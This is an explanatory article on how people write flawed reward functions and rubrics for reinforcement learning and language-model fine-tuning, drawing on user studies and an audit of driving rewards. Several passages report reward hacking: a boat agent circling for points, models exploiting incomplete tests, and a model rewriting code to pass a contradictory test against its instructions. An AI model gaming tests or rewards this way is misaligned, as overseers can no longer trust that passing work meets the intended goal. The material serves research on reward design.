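# Errors people make when writing objectives for learning systems, and what reduces them

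## What is an objective for a learning system, and what counts as an error in writing one?

A learning system is a computer program that acquires its behaviour through training. Its developers supply a way of scoring its attempts, and a training procedure adjusts the system until its attempts score higher, whereas in an ordinary program the programmer spells out each step. Whatever supplies the score is the system's objective. It may be a rule that awards points, a test, a list of marking criteria, or a second program that has learned to imitate human judgements. An objective is one kind of specification, which is any written statement of what a system should do. Ordinary programs, spreadsheet formulas and logical formulas are also specifications. People write objectives, directly or indirectly, and what they write is the only information the training procedure has about what they wanted.

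### Reinforcement learning in one example

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a score. For example, the program that steers a simulated boat on a race course is an agent. At each moment the boat is in some state (its position, heading and speed) and the agent picks an action (a setting of rudder and throttle), which leads to the next state. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, and the sequence of states and actions in one run is a trajectory. A reward function gives a number to each step.

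The designer wants the boat to finish the race, so crossing the line earns 10 and ends the run. An untrained policy steers more or less at random and may never reach the line, so the designer adds some encouragement on the way: a progress reward of 1 for each lap of a loop of buoys partway along the course. (Adding rewards for steps thought to lead to success is called reward shaping.)

Training maximises the return, which is the sum of rewards over the whole trajectory, usually with later rewards discounted. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If γ applies per lap, a reward one lap later counts γ times as much, a reward two laps later γ² times, and so on. Suppose the trip from the loop to the finish takes as long as one lap. Counting from the first reward, a boat that heads straight for the line has a return of 10. A boat that circles for ever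 has

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1 / (1 − γ).

Circling forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 5 when γ = 0.8 and 20 when γ = 0.95. Finishing immediately has a return of 10, so it is better in the first case and worse in the second. The two are equal at γ = 0.9. Above that value, circling for a while and then finishing is also worse than circling forever, because n laps followed by the finish have a return of 1/(1 − γ) + γⁿ(10 − 1/(1 − γ)). The term in brackets is negative, so the return keeps rising with n. The best policy therefore never finishes, even though the reward for finishing is ten times the reward for a lap.

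In practice the discount factor usually applies per time step, so changing the length of a step can introduce another error. At γ = 0.99 per step, if a lap takes ten steps, circling is worth about 10.5, slightly more than finishing. If somebody makes the simulation finer, so that the same lap takes twenty steps, circling is worth about 5.5 and the boat heads for the finish line, even though the reward function hasn't changed. This example supports the approach in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), which treats the discount factor, the time step and the conditions that end a run as parts of the problem specification alongside the reward function.

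The boat example is based on a real case. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that played the racing game Coast Runners with an added reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The agent went in circles and hit the same blocks over and over.

### Where people write when they fine-tune a language model

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further towards a narrower goal, often with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus the text produced so far, the action is the next piece of text, and a finished answer is a trajectory. In the simplest arrangement, the only reward is a score for the whole answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, for example, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 answers to each prompt from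 a small model, had another language model score them, and used the scores to update the small model so that better-scoring answers became more likely.

The score can come from a reward model, a second network that developers train to predict which of two answers people prefer. People write this objective indirectly, since developers write instructions for the raters and the reward model learns from the raters' choices. The score can also come from a verifier, a program or model that decides whether an answer is correct, for instance by comparing it with a stored solution or by running submitted code against tests. People write the stored solutions, the matching rule and the tests.

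A rubric sits between the two. It is a list of criteria by which a judge, often a language model, scores an answer. Gunjal and colleagues give each criterion j a weight wⱼ and let cⱼ be 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, so that for k criteria the reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ).

A verifier is equivalent to a rubric with one criterion of weight 1. In the experiments, a language model wrote the rubrics, with 7 to 20 items per prompt, but people wrote that model's instructions and chose the weight for each label: 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Those four numbers determine much of the objective. If a rubric has one item of each kind, an answer that lacks the essential item but meets the other three scores 1.9/2.9, or about 0.66. An answer that has the essential item and avoids the pitfall, but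 omits the other two, gets the same score. Whether the two answers deserve the same score depends on what the people using the system want, which the formula can't determine. The variant that did best overall dropped the numbers and let the judge form one overall rating from the labelled criteria. The writer then doesn't have to tune the weights, but nobody can tell from the rubric how the judge weighs the criteria.

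Human feedback, AI feedback and verifiable rewards are all stand-ins for something harder to measure, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) groups them as "proxy evaluators". According to *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an automated reward has to run at scale with little compute, so it tends to score what is easy to check, such as a keyword or a format.

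### The writer's error and the system's exploitation of it

The intended objective is what the writer or the people the system serves want, whether or not anybody wrote it down. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests treating a written reward function as evidence about the intended one. The designer made sure that the reward led to the right behaviour in the situations they had in mind. In a new situation, such as terrain they never pictured, the same reward may lead to behaviour they don't want.

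Reward misdesign means writing a reward function whose best-scoring behaviour is not the intended behaviour. The boat's reward function at γ = 0.95 is misdesigned even if no one ever trains a system on it. Reward hacking happens when a trained system scores well on the written objective while failing the intended one. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and earned reward according to the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm hacked this reward by flipping the red block over. The reward function was misdesigned because it didn't require the red block to be the right way up and on top of the blue one.

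The same flaw can also go unexploited. *Countdown-Code* (2026) fine-tuned several models on example answers that included some exploits, then trained them on the same flawed reward. Two Qwen models ended with hacking rates above 96%. Llama 3.1-8B, which is about the same size and was prepared the same way, stayed near zero, so a designer who had tried only Llama would have seen no sign of the flaw.

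Assigning fault is harder when the written instructions conflict. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave finished models, with no further training, 20 small coding tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the specification. The models were told to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task counted as accepted once all tests passed. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote its solution to pass the contradictory test in 103 of 120 runs, while two Claude models did so in none of 240. Ozer and Nti call this cheating, and the models' reasoning usually identified the conflict. Yet when they added guidance that the specification took priority, and that the model should leave such a test failing and report it, there was no cheating in 280 runs across seven models. They added this comparison after the main experiment and label it exploratory,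 but the effect was large. The conflict in the instructions was the writer's error however a model resolved it, though the resolution depended on the model.

A design error can also lie outside the formula, in an assumption about the environment. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk, but a bug in the simulator let it hook its legs together and slide along the ground. They count this as misspecification too, because the task rested on a false assumption about the simulated physics. They add that such assumptions often concern details the designer never thought about.

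### Do better optimisers make the error costlier?

The usual argument is that a weak training procedure may never find the loophole in a flawed objective, and so end up close to what the designer wanted, while a strong one finds it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine flawed reward functions for four simulated tasks (traffic control, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game), paired each with a "true" reward that stood for the intended objective, and trained agents of different sizes on the flawed ones.

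In one task, an agent controlled a car merging onto a highway. The true reward was based on commuting time, but the flawed reward used average speed instead. Small networks learned to merge, while larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, which meant the many cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, because the passengers on the ramp never reached their destinations. Five of the nine flawed rewards led to a drop in true reward, and in four of those the drop came abruptly at some network size. Pan and colleagues call such an abrupt change a phase transition.

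The flaws fell into three kinds. In a misweighting, the writer includes the right considerations in the wrong proportions, and one of the four cases led to a drop in the true reward. In an "ontological misspecification" (the paper's term), the writer measures the wrong quantity for the concept, such as speed instead of commuting time, and three of the four cases led to a drop. The single case of wrong scope, in which the reward covered only part of the road, also led to a drop. Nine cases are too few to rank the kinds. The flawed and true rewards mostly had a strong positive correlation, even where hacking occurred, which makes flaws harder to catch by inspection.

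Newer results on language models agree only in part. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained coding models from one family on the same incomplete set of tests. They counted an answer as a hack if it scored at least 80% on those tests and under 10% on the complete set. As in Pan's results, hacking rose with model size, and the rate at the end of training was 8% at 1.5 billion parameters, 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion. Yao and colleagues found the opposite trend. They trained models to answer or refuse questions about images, with a reward that scored only the form of the answer and favoured refusal. Hacking fell from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 18.3% at 32 billion. Even so, a judge model rated the largest model's answers worse than before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of comparisons. A reward that also checked answers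 against references cut that figure to 26.4%.

The difference may be due to how hard each exploit was to find. Refusing takes no skill, so even the smallest model did it, while a coding model had to work out what the tests didn't check. If so, greater capability helps a system both find loopholes and earn the score honestly, and whether it leads to more exploitation overall depends on the flaw in the objective.

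Comparisons between different developers' models are also mixed. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found that more capable models generally exploited faulty tests more often, but that newer Claude models did so less than an older one. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set agents 30 large programming tasks. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests. Every model did worse on hidden tests of the same requirements, though the drop was smaller for stronger models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that such comparisons cannot separate the effect of scale from that of training, prompting or architecture. The studies by Pan, Beigi and Yao avoid much of that problem by varying size within one set-up. But the researchers planted the flaws themselves, so these studies measure what follows from a bad objective, not how often people write one.

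### Slips, lapses, mistakes and misconceptions

Calling a reward function misdesigned doesn't explain how its writer went wrong. Psychologists often classify errors using a scheme by James Reason. According to *The interrelatedness of error prevention and error management*, in a slip or a lapse the action does not go as planned, whereas in a mistake the plan is inadequate. A slip is a failure of attention, and a lapse is a failure of memory. *Micro-Behavioral Accidental Click Detection System for Preventing Slip-Based Human Error* gives "I did not mean to do it" as the typical reaction to a slip and "I forgot!" as the typical reaction to a lapse.

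Mahaju, Carver and Bradshaw (2023), in *Human Error Management in Requirements Engineering*, apply these classes to errors made by people who work out and write down what software should do. Their everyday examples include throwing the egg into the bin instead of the shell, and walking into a room and forgetting why. Training and motivation do not always prevent such errors. In an experiment they describe, 23 of 55 students in a programming contest left out a small sub-task that came after the main one.

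The boat's designer could make any of these errors. Typing 1 instead of 10 for the finish is a slip. Leaving out a planned penalty for ramming other boats is a lapse. Rewarding laps of the buoys in the belief that they lead towards the finish is a mistake. Proofreading will catch the typing error but not the mistake, because the reward is written as the designer intended.

A misconception is a stable wrong belief about what a notation or a system means. The designer might think that an agent goes for the largest single reward, so 10 for finishing must beat 1 for a lap. That belief also produces the circling boat, and it will produce the same fault in the designer's next reward function. In *Little Tricky Logic*, a study of how people read and write a formal logic, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) separate misconceptions from errors in general. They call the latter "mistakes", using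 the word more loosely than Reason does. A wrong answer may come from tiredness or a misread question, so to trace it to a belief, a researcher has to connect it to what the person intended. To do this, they had 11 students explain their reasoning aloud in one round of the study.

The cause of an error determines what will reduce it. Mahaju and colleagues recall that pilots in the Second World War kept confusing the landing-gear lever with the flap lever, which had the same shape and sat beside it. The pilots already knew what each lever did, so more instruction would have helped little, but redesigning the controls reduced the accidents. By contrast, a designer who misunderstands return may gain nothing from a better-designed editor.

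Researchers can rarely tell these causes apart by auditing finished reward functions. If a published function for a self-driving car has no penalty for collisions, its author may have forgotten the penalty, judged it unnecessary, or never thought of collisions, and the function looks the same in each case. To find out which happened, someone has to watch people write reward functions or ask them.

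## What mistakes do reinforcement learning experts make when they write a reward function?

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners about the last reward function they had designed. They also watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning write a reward function for a small game while thinking aloud. Sixteen of the 30 submitted a reward function whose best policy, in at least some layouts of the game, was not the policy they wanted.

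### Trial and error as the normal method

The survey went to the AI research divisions of two large companies and to two American research universities, and only people who had designed a reward function in the past year could answer. Of the 24 respondents, 22 (92%) had refined their latest reward function by trial and error: they trained an agent, looked at the result, edited the reward function and trained again. Knox and colleagues found the same in every publication covered by their audit of driving rewards. Survey respondents could choose more than one answer about how they had started. Fifteen had relied on intuition about how the agent would learn, fifteen had started from a reward function someone else had written, and ten had started by specifying a performance objective for the task.

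Most of their checks came after training. Eighteen watched the finished agent and 15 plotted some performance measure, but only two scored example trajectories, the one check that doesn't require training an agent. Thirteen had edited the reward function because learning had stalled, and seven had edited it to close a loophole they caught the agent exploiting. An edit that speeds up learning can also change which behaviour scores best, and a designer who is watching the learning curve may not notice.

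The method is still in use. For an early 2026 newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use training tasks for language models. The interviewees consistently ranked robustness against reward hacking first among the qualities of a good task, and one founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations". For simulated robots, language models can now write and revise the reward function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods that do this. It tests 30 variations on the cycle of writing and revising, such as changing how much feedback the language model receives, and finds that only four clearly help. Each extra round tends to help less, probably because most of these reward functions are weighted sums and the later rounds mainly adjust the weights.

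### A game with four numbers to fill in

Booth and colleagues used a game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a small grid that has food in one corner, water in another and a few walls. Each run lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. Eating removes hunger for one step, but it works only at the food and only if the agent isn't thirsty. Drinking at the water removes thirst, which then has a 10% chance of returning at each step. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger, so the agent has to keep going back for water.

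A reward function for this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The goal itself, written in that order, is [0, 0, 1, 1], which gives one point for each step without hunger. Participants could have entered those numbers immediately, and every available learning algorithm was able to learn from them.

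Each session lasted an hour and paid $40, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. Participants chose the four numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings, including the discount factor. They had to train at least three agents. During training they could see graphs of the true goal and of the return under their own reward function, and a map of where the agent spent its time. Five minutes before the end they submitted their best combination. The first 12 participants worked on a 6 × 6 grid and struggled, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 grid.

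A trained agent may do badly because the reward function is wrong or because training went badly. To separate the two, Booth and colleagues used value iteration, which computes a best policy directly from the full rules of the game. It keeps an estimate V(s) of the highest return available from each state s, and updates every estimate over and over by the rule

V(s) ← maximum over actions of the expected value of r + γV(s′),

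where r is the reward for the step and s′ is the next state. When the estimates stop changing by more than a small amount, the best policy is to take the maximising action in each state. The researchers did this once with the plain goal and a discount factor of 0.99, and once with each participant's own four numbers and discount factor. They then ran both policies in 100 test runs. If the two policies achieved the same number of steps without hunger, the participant's reward function counted as valid for that layout.

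| Grid | Participants | Valid in the easiest layouts | Valid in the hardest layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 12 | 10 (food 5 steps from water) | 4 (16 steps) |
| 4 × 4 | 18 | 15 (3 steps) | 10 (9 steps) |
| Both | 30 | 25 (83%) | 14 (47%) |

The instructions explained that food and water could be in any two corners, so a correct reward function had to work in all 12 layouts. But trial and error was a poor way to check this. Food and water are in opposite corners in only four of the 12 layouts, and the game picked a layout at random for each training session. Someone who trained an agent once on a reward function had a two-in-three chance of never testing it on one of those four. Participants tried 4.1 different reward functions on average, which left little time to test any of them repeatedly.

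### One participant's reward function, worked by hand

Participant P23 submitted the reward function [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. It looks sensible because the worst state has the lowest number, the best state has the highest, and the two mixed states are in between. Whether it works depends on how far the food is from the water.

A simplified version of the game shows why. Suppose that thirst returns exactly 10 steps after a drink (10 is the average in the real game), and ignore discounting and the step spent drinking. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is always hungry and never thirsty, so it earns 0.5 per step. If the food is 3 steps away, an agent that goes to eat walks for 3 steps at 0.5, eats for 7 steps at 1.0, and walks back thirsty for 3 steps at −0.05:

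3 × 0.5 + 7 × 1.0 − 3 × 0.05 = 8.35 over 13 steps, or 0.64 per step.

That is better than staying at the water. If the food is 9 steps away, there is time to eat only once before thirst returns:

9 × 0.5 + 1 × 1.0 − 9 × 0.05 = 5.05 over 19 steps, or 0.27 per step.

P23's reward function is valid when food and water are in adjacent corners but invalid when they are in opposite corners. In the opposite-corner layout, the policy that earns the most reward is to stand at the water and never eat, which is the worst possible result for the stated goal. Value iteration on the full game gave the same answer for both layouts.

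The same arithmetic works for any numbers. Call the reward for being hungry and thirsty a, the reward for being only hungry b, and the reward for being neither e. With the food d steps away (and d below 10), the trip is worth making if

10b < (10 − d)e + d·a.

For P23's numbers, b has to be below 0.685 when d is 3 and below 0.055 when d is 9. It was 0.5. Changing only b, to 0, would have repaired the reward function in both cases.

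The inequality also shows why a harsh penalty for the worst state can backfire. The agent has to be hungry and thirsty on the way back from the food, so the penalty applies to every trip. With a = −1, e = 1 and d = 9, the inequality requires b to be below −0.8. The condition is less strict in the real game, because thirst comes at random and some trips allow a long meal, but the penalty still makes trips to the food less rewarding.

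At some point in the session, P23 said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", since the agent would collect reward at the water instead of looking for food. They added that a penalty for being hungry and thirsty made things worse. Both remarks describe the fault in the reward function they submitted, so P23 doesn't seem to have misunderstood how agents use reward. Perhaps they never calculated the total reward for a distant corner, or had watched the agent succeed in an easy layout. Someone who understands how agents use reward can still choose the wrong values, and these are hard to check by eye.

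### Judging states one at a time

According to Booth and colleagues, 83% of participants set the numbers by ranking the states, without reasoning about sums. P25, for instance, gave 1 to the best state, being neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 to the worst, being both. P25 also decided that not being thirsty was better than not being hungry. The resulting reward function was [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], and the best policy under it is to drink indefinitely.

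P25's ranking is a defensible description of how good each state is. But a learning algorithm maximises the return, so it also matters how long the agent can stay in each state and which states it must pass through to reach another. The agent can stay in the second-best state indefinitely, while the best one lasts only until thirst returns. Only 30% of participants mentioned reward accumulating or how often the agent would visit each state. Knox and Stone had earlier found similar short-sightedness in untrained people who taught agents by giving them rewards.

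Booth and colleagues judge this habit to be the main cause of the invalid reward functions. Their evidence is qualitative. They summarised every statement in the transcripts and grouped the 990 summaries into themes. They don't report how often the people who ranked states failed compared with the people who didn't. Ranking doesn't always lead to failure, since 25 of the 30 experts ranked states and 14 submitted a reward function that was valid in the hardest layouts, so at least nine of those who ranked states submitted a valid one. But a ranking fixes only the order of the four numbers, and whether the agent ever eats depends on their sizes.

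The transcripts also show how people chose the sizes. P25 had "heard that reward scaling is pretty important", which the researchers class as folklore. P28 gave one state an "arbitrary small value". But about half the participants named a specific fault at least once before making a change. P5, for example, realised that a large penalty for being hungry and thirsty was also punishing the agent for walking back to the water.

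### Shaping when nothing requires it

All but one of the participants (97%) added rewards or penalties to the plain goal, even though [0, 0, 1, 1] would have been enough. This makes more sense on harder tasks, such as the boat race, where an untrained policy may never reach the goal. Of the 24 practitioners in the survey, 15 had shaped their most recent reward function.

A designer can safely add extra reward by picking any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, then adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) gives the proof for runs that never end. When the discounted additions are summed over a trajectory, the Φ terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. No action can change that amount, so the best policy stays the same.

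The participants in Hungry Thirsty couldn't use this method. A safe bonus depends on both the state the agent leaves and the state it enters, but each of the four numbers they chose could depend on only one state. An agent given a bonus for not being thirsty therefore collected it again at every step it spent at the water, just as the boat in the race earned a point for every lap.

### Overfitting a reward function to one algorithm

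Someone who keeps editing a reward function until the agent learns well is also fitting it to one learning algorithm with one group of settings. Booth and colleagues call the combination of algorithm, settings and environment a learning context. Let M be performance on the true goal, which here is the number of steps without hunger. A reward function r₁ is overfit to a context D₁ if some other reward function r₂ exists for which

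average M with r₁ in D₁ > average M with r₂ in D₁, but
average M with r₁ across D < average M with r₂ across D,

where D is a wider range of contexts. In other words, r₁ gives better results in the context where the designer tuned it and worse results in general.

To test how much the context matters, they let each of the four numbers take one of nine values between −1 and 1. They dropped the combinations that plainly made standing at the water the best policy, which left 5,196 reward functions. For each one they trained 10 agents by Q-learning, a simple algorithm that stores an estimated return for every action in every state. They ranked the reward functions by the number of steps the agents spent without hunger over all of training, then changed the discount factor and ranked them again.

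They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. It was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, 0.04 between 0.99 and 0.5, and 0.12 between 0.8 and 0.5. Leaving ties aside, two rankings that agree on a share p of pairs have τ = 2p − 1, so these rankings agreed on only 52% to 56% of pairs. Knowing which of two reward functions did better at one discount factor therefore barely helped predict which would do better at another.

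Some of this disagreement reflects a change in which behaviour is best, rather than tuning. The discount factor affects this, as it did for the boat, so the same four numbers can be right for the task at 0.8 and wrong at 0.99. Changing the learning rate is a cleaner test, because it alters how far each new experience shifts the algorithm's estimates without affecting which policy is best. Lowering it from 0.25 to 0.05 gave a τ of 0.11, so the rankings depend heavily on how the agent learns. They also partly reflect speed, since an agent that learned the right policy late in training scored poorly.

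One simple reward function, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], did well at all three discount factors and was the best at 0.99. It is the plain goal multiplied by 0.55 and lowered by 0.05. When Booth and colleagues reran the leading reward functions 1,000 times each, it roughly equalled the original winner at a discount factor of 0.5 and beat the original winner at 0.8. At the higher learning rate, however, it did much worse than a shaped alternative.

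They also compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks (A2C, DDQN and PPO), using 107 reward functions that participants had tried and that were valid in easy layouts. The values of τ ranged from −0.08 to 0.25, and with so few reward functions, most of these values were not statistically distinguishable from zero. One reward function, [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], averaged 232,055 steps without hunger under DDQN and 107 under A2C, out of a possible million. The best reward function for both PPO and A2C was the plain goal, [0, 0, 1, 1], so in this game a designer would often have done best to use the goal itself as the reward function.

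*Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024), an independent study, also found complex dependencies between rewards and settings, this time in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. It therefore argues for tuning both together.

The number of the 30 participants who overfitted is less certain. Booth and colleagues used standard versions of A2C, DDQN and PPO to retrain agents on every reward function each person had tried. They counted a participant as overfitting if, under any of the three algorithms, an earlier reward function beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 steps without hunger. By that measure, 15 of 22 (68%) overfitted. For instance, P20 tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which averaged 138,092 under DDQN, and then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which averaged 1,031.

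This measure is generous, because a participant with four attempts and three algorithms has many chances to be counted as overfitting. It also leaves out the algorithm and settings that the participant chose, so it doesn't show that the submitted reward function was better in its own context, as the definition requires. Some of the 15 may simply have picked a worse reward function. Another measure, in the paper's appendix, averages over the three algorithms, and by that measure 11 of 24 (46%) overfitted. The lower figure is safer to quote, though it also ignores the participant's own algorithm.

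### How far the findings carry

The 30 participants were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, five research master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. A course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify. They knew the theory, but many had probably designed few reward functions for real use, and they had only an hour. Their bonus depended on how well the submitted agent learned, which may have encouraged them to look for fast learning instead of a reward function that was correct in every layout. In the hardest layouts, 47% succeeded, but with only 30 people in the sample, the success rate in the population they came from could easily be anywhere from about 30% to 64%.

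In other ways the study made the job easier than it usually is. Participants had only four numbers to choose, the goal could be written exactly, and they could see it graphed during training. Designers of driving or assistance systems often have no such measure, and Booth and colleagues point out that the study's method wouldn't work without one. The study also had no comparison group that designed rewards in some other way, so it shows that these errors are common among people who work by trial and error, but not that trial and error causes them.

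The closest study to a replication used a harder task and more senior participants. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate, to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander. Participants saw pairs of video clips with the return their current weights gave each clip, and they knew which clip an expert preferred, but they did not train agents during the session. Six also had a score that measured agreement with the expert. The other five did not, and they adjusted their weights about 50 times on average. When the researchers trained agents on those five final reward functions, four produced agents that never touched down on the landing pad in 125 test flights. The fifth succeeded 99% of the time.

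Five people are too few to estimate a failure rate, but their weights suggest what went wrong. Two of the four failures included weights that appear to have the wrong sign. One participant rewarded the lander for moving away from the pad. Another gave it 20 points for crashing, possibly because the expert had preferred a quick crash to a slow one in some of the clips. The other two failures had sensible signs throughout, so the weights were probably out of proportion. One of these participants gave 10 points for a safe landing and took away 0.1 for each step with the main engine on, so 100 steps of firing cancelled the whole reward for landing. This may be the same error as in Hungry Thirsty, where a number that looks small for one step becomes large when it is added up over many. Ten of the 11 participants also rewarded progress along the way instead of only the landing, though here, unlike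 in Hungry Thirsty, they may have needed to.

Recognising a good reward function is difficult too. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions based on those from the Hungry Thirsty study. Without aid, they picked the better one 65% of the time on average, and 55% of them did no better than chance.

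## What flaws turn up in published reward functions?

The practitioners in the game studies had little time and small tasks. Researchers who publish a reward function can take longer, and reviewers read their work before publication. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues audited 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving policies. They had enough detail to calculate a drive's return under nine of the reward functions. Seven of those nine give a higher return to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays parked.

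### Eight checks on 19 papers

The 19 papers, all published between 2017 and 2020, include every one on the subject that the auditors found in leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from specialist driving venues. The auditors chose ten arbitrarily for closer study and wrote to their authors, because nine did not fully state the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a run. They then applied eight "sanity checks". A reward function that fails any of the first five has a fault, while failing any of the last three is only a warning.

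| Check | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward steers how the car drives instead of measuring what the drive achieves, and nobody has shown that this is harmless | 13 of 19 papers shaped the reward |
| Preference order | A drive has a higher return than another that everybody would prefer | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | Driving has a higher return than parking even at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 |
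| Loopholes | Trained agents behave badly in a way that the reward encourages | 1 mild case |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters has no effect on the reward | 10 of 10 |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | The designers tuned the reward function by watching agents learn | 8 of 8 that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem specification | 9 of 10 |

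Some of these results depend on judgement. The auditors drew up their own list of eight outcomes that matter in driving, for instance, and with a shorter list they would have found fewer missing attributes. The results for preference order and risk tolerance come from arithmetic that anyone can repeat.

### A crash halfway compared with a parked car

To check the preference order, the auditor picks two trajectories that any reasonable person would rank in the same order and computes the return of each. Knox and colleagues assumed that the car drives well until it crashes, and they did not discount rewards. They left out the tenth paper because cars apparently cannot collide in its simulation. The scale differs from task to task, so returns can be compared only within each row.

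| Driving task | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd of pedestrians | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Turn at an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town, CARLA simulator's own benchmark | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town, following turn commands | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town, with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Town, following a precomputed path | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
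| Highway | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

(For the first crash, the preprint's appendix prints −515.71, but the speed and formula it gives lead to −2,342, and so does its final result for that paper.)

The crash penalties are tiny compared with what the car earns by moving. In the roundabout task, a car at the best speed earns 5 points every tenth of a second and a collision subtracts 10, so about 0.2 seconds of driving make up for a crash. The car collects the 5 points 250 times on a full trip. In the CARLA benchmark, the car earns 1 point per metre of progress. Complete collision damage subtracts 0.00002 points, as the auditors read the damage scale, and a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress cancels that. One of the Lunar Lander participants made the same kind of error with the engine penalty, which grew larger than the reward for landing.

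Discounting would not fix any of the seven reward functions, because the crash comes at the end of the drive and its penalty would shrink more than the rewards before it. One of the seven is for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Excluding it changes the count from seven of nine to six of eight.

A penalty for each time step creates another danger. If an obstacle blocks the road, the penalties for waiting behind it may add up to more than the penalty for hitting it (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*). The roundabout reward function subtracts 0.1 every tenth of a second, so waiting for ten seconds is penalized as much as a collision.

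### The crash rate at which driving stops paying

The first two reward functions in the table put the crash, the parked car and the arrival in the right order. But no policy is certain to arrive, so the gaps between the returns matter too. Suppose that a trip ends in arrival with probability p and in a crash otherwise. For some value of p, driving has the same expected return as parking:

return(parked) = p × return(arrival) + (1 − p) × return(crash).

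The auditors call this value of p the indifference point. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a lecture, uses an example in which arriving has a return of 10, parking 0 and crashing −50. Then

0 = 10p − 50(1 − p), so p = 50/60 = 5/6.

A policy that crashes on one trip in six breaks even with never driving at all, and any policy that crashes less often has a higher return than parking. The audit converts this to a distance by counting the trip with the crash as half a route. On a 10 km route, that makes

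(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × 10 km = (5 + 0.5) × 10 km = 55 km per collision.

For comparison, the auditors estimated that a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 has a police-recorded collision roughly once every 2,000 km. For driving that dangerous to just break even on the 10 km route, the crash penalty would have to be about 2,000 points instead of 50. They assumed that alcohol multiplies the crash rate by 37, so demanding the standard of sober drivers of the same age would mean multiplying the 2,000-point penalty by about 37.

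None of the nine published reward functions requires driving even as safe as the drunk teenager's. The two that pass the ordering check break even at 1.02 km per collision (the crowd) and 0.11 km (the intersection). These distances are short partly because the routes are only 40 and 20 metres long, so the crash rate per trip is a fairer measure. At break-even, that rate is one trip in 26 for the crowd and one in six for the intersection. A driver as dangerous as the drunk teenager would crash about once in 100,000 crossings of that intersection. The human figures are rough and omit unreported collisions, but correcting them would not close the gap.

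The break-even crash rate also depends on settings unrelated to crashes, such as the time limit. The intersection paper has a second version of the task, with a blocked view and a time limit of 60 seconds instead of 20, so a parked car collects three times as much time penalty. If everything else stays the same, including the crash penalty, driving scores the same as staying parked at about one crash in three trips.

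### Can an agent learn under a heavy crash penalty?

Designers have a reason to keep crash penalties low. An untrained agent crashes often, and if the penalty is large, the agent may learn never to move. In Knox's example, an agent that crashes on half its trips gains by driving only if the penalty is less than 10. The limit rises to 50 when the agent crashes on one trip in six, and to 1,990 when it crashes on one trip in 200.

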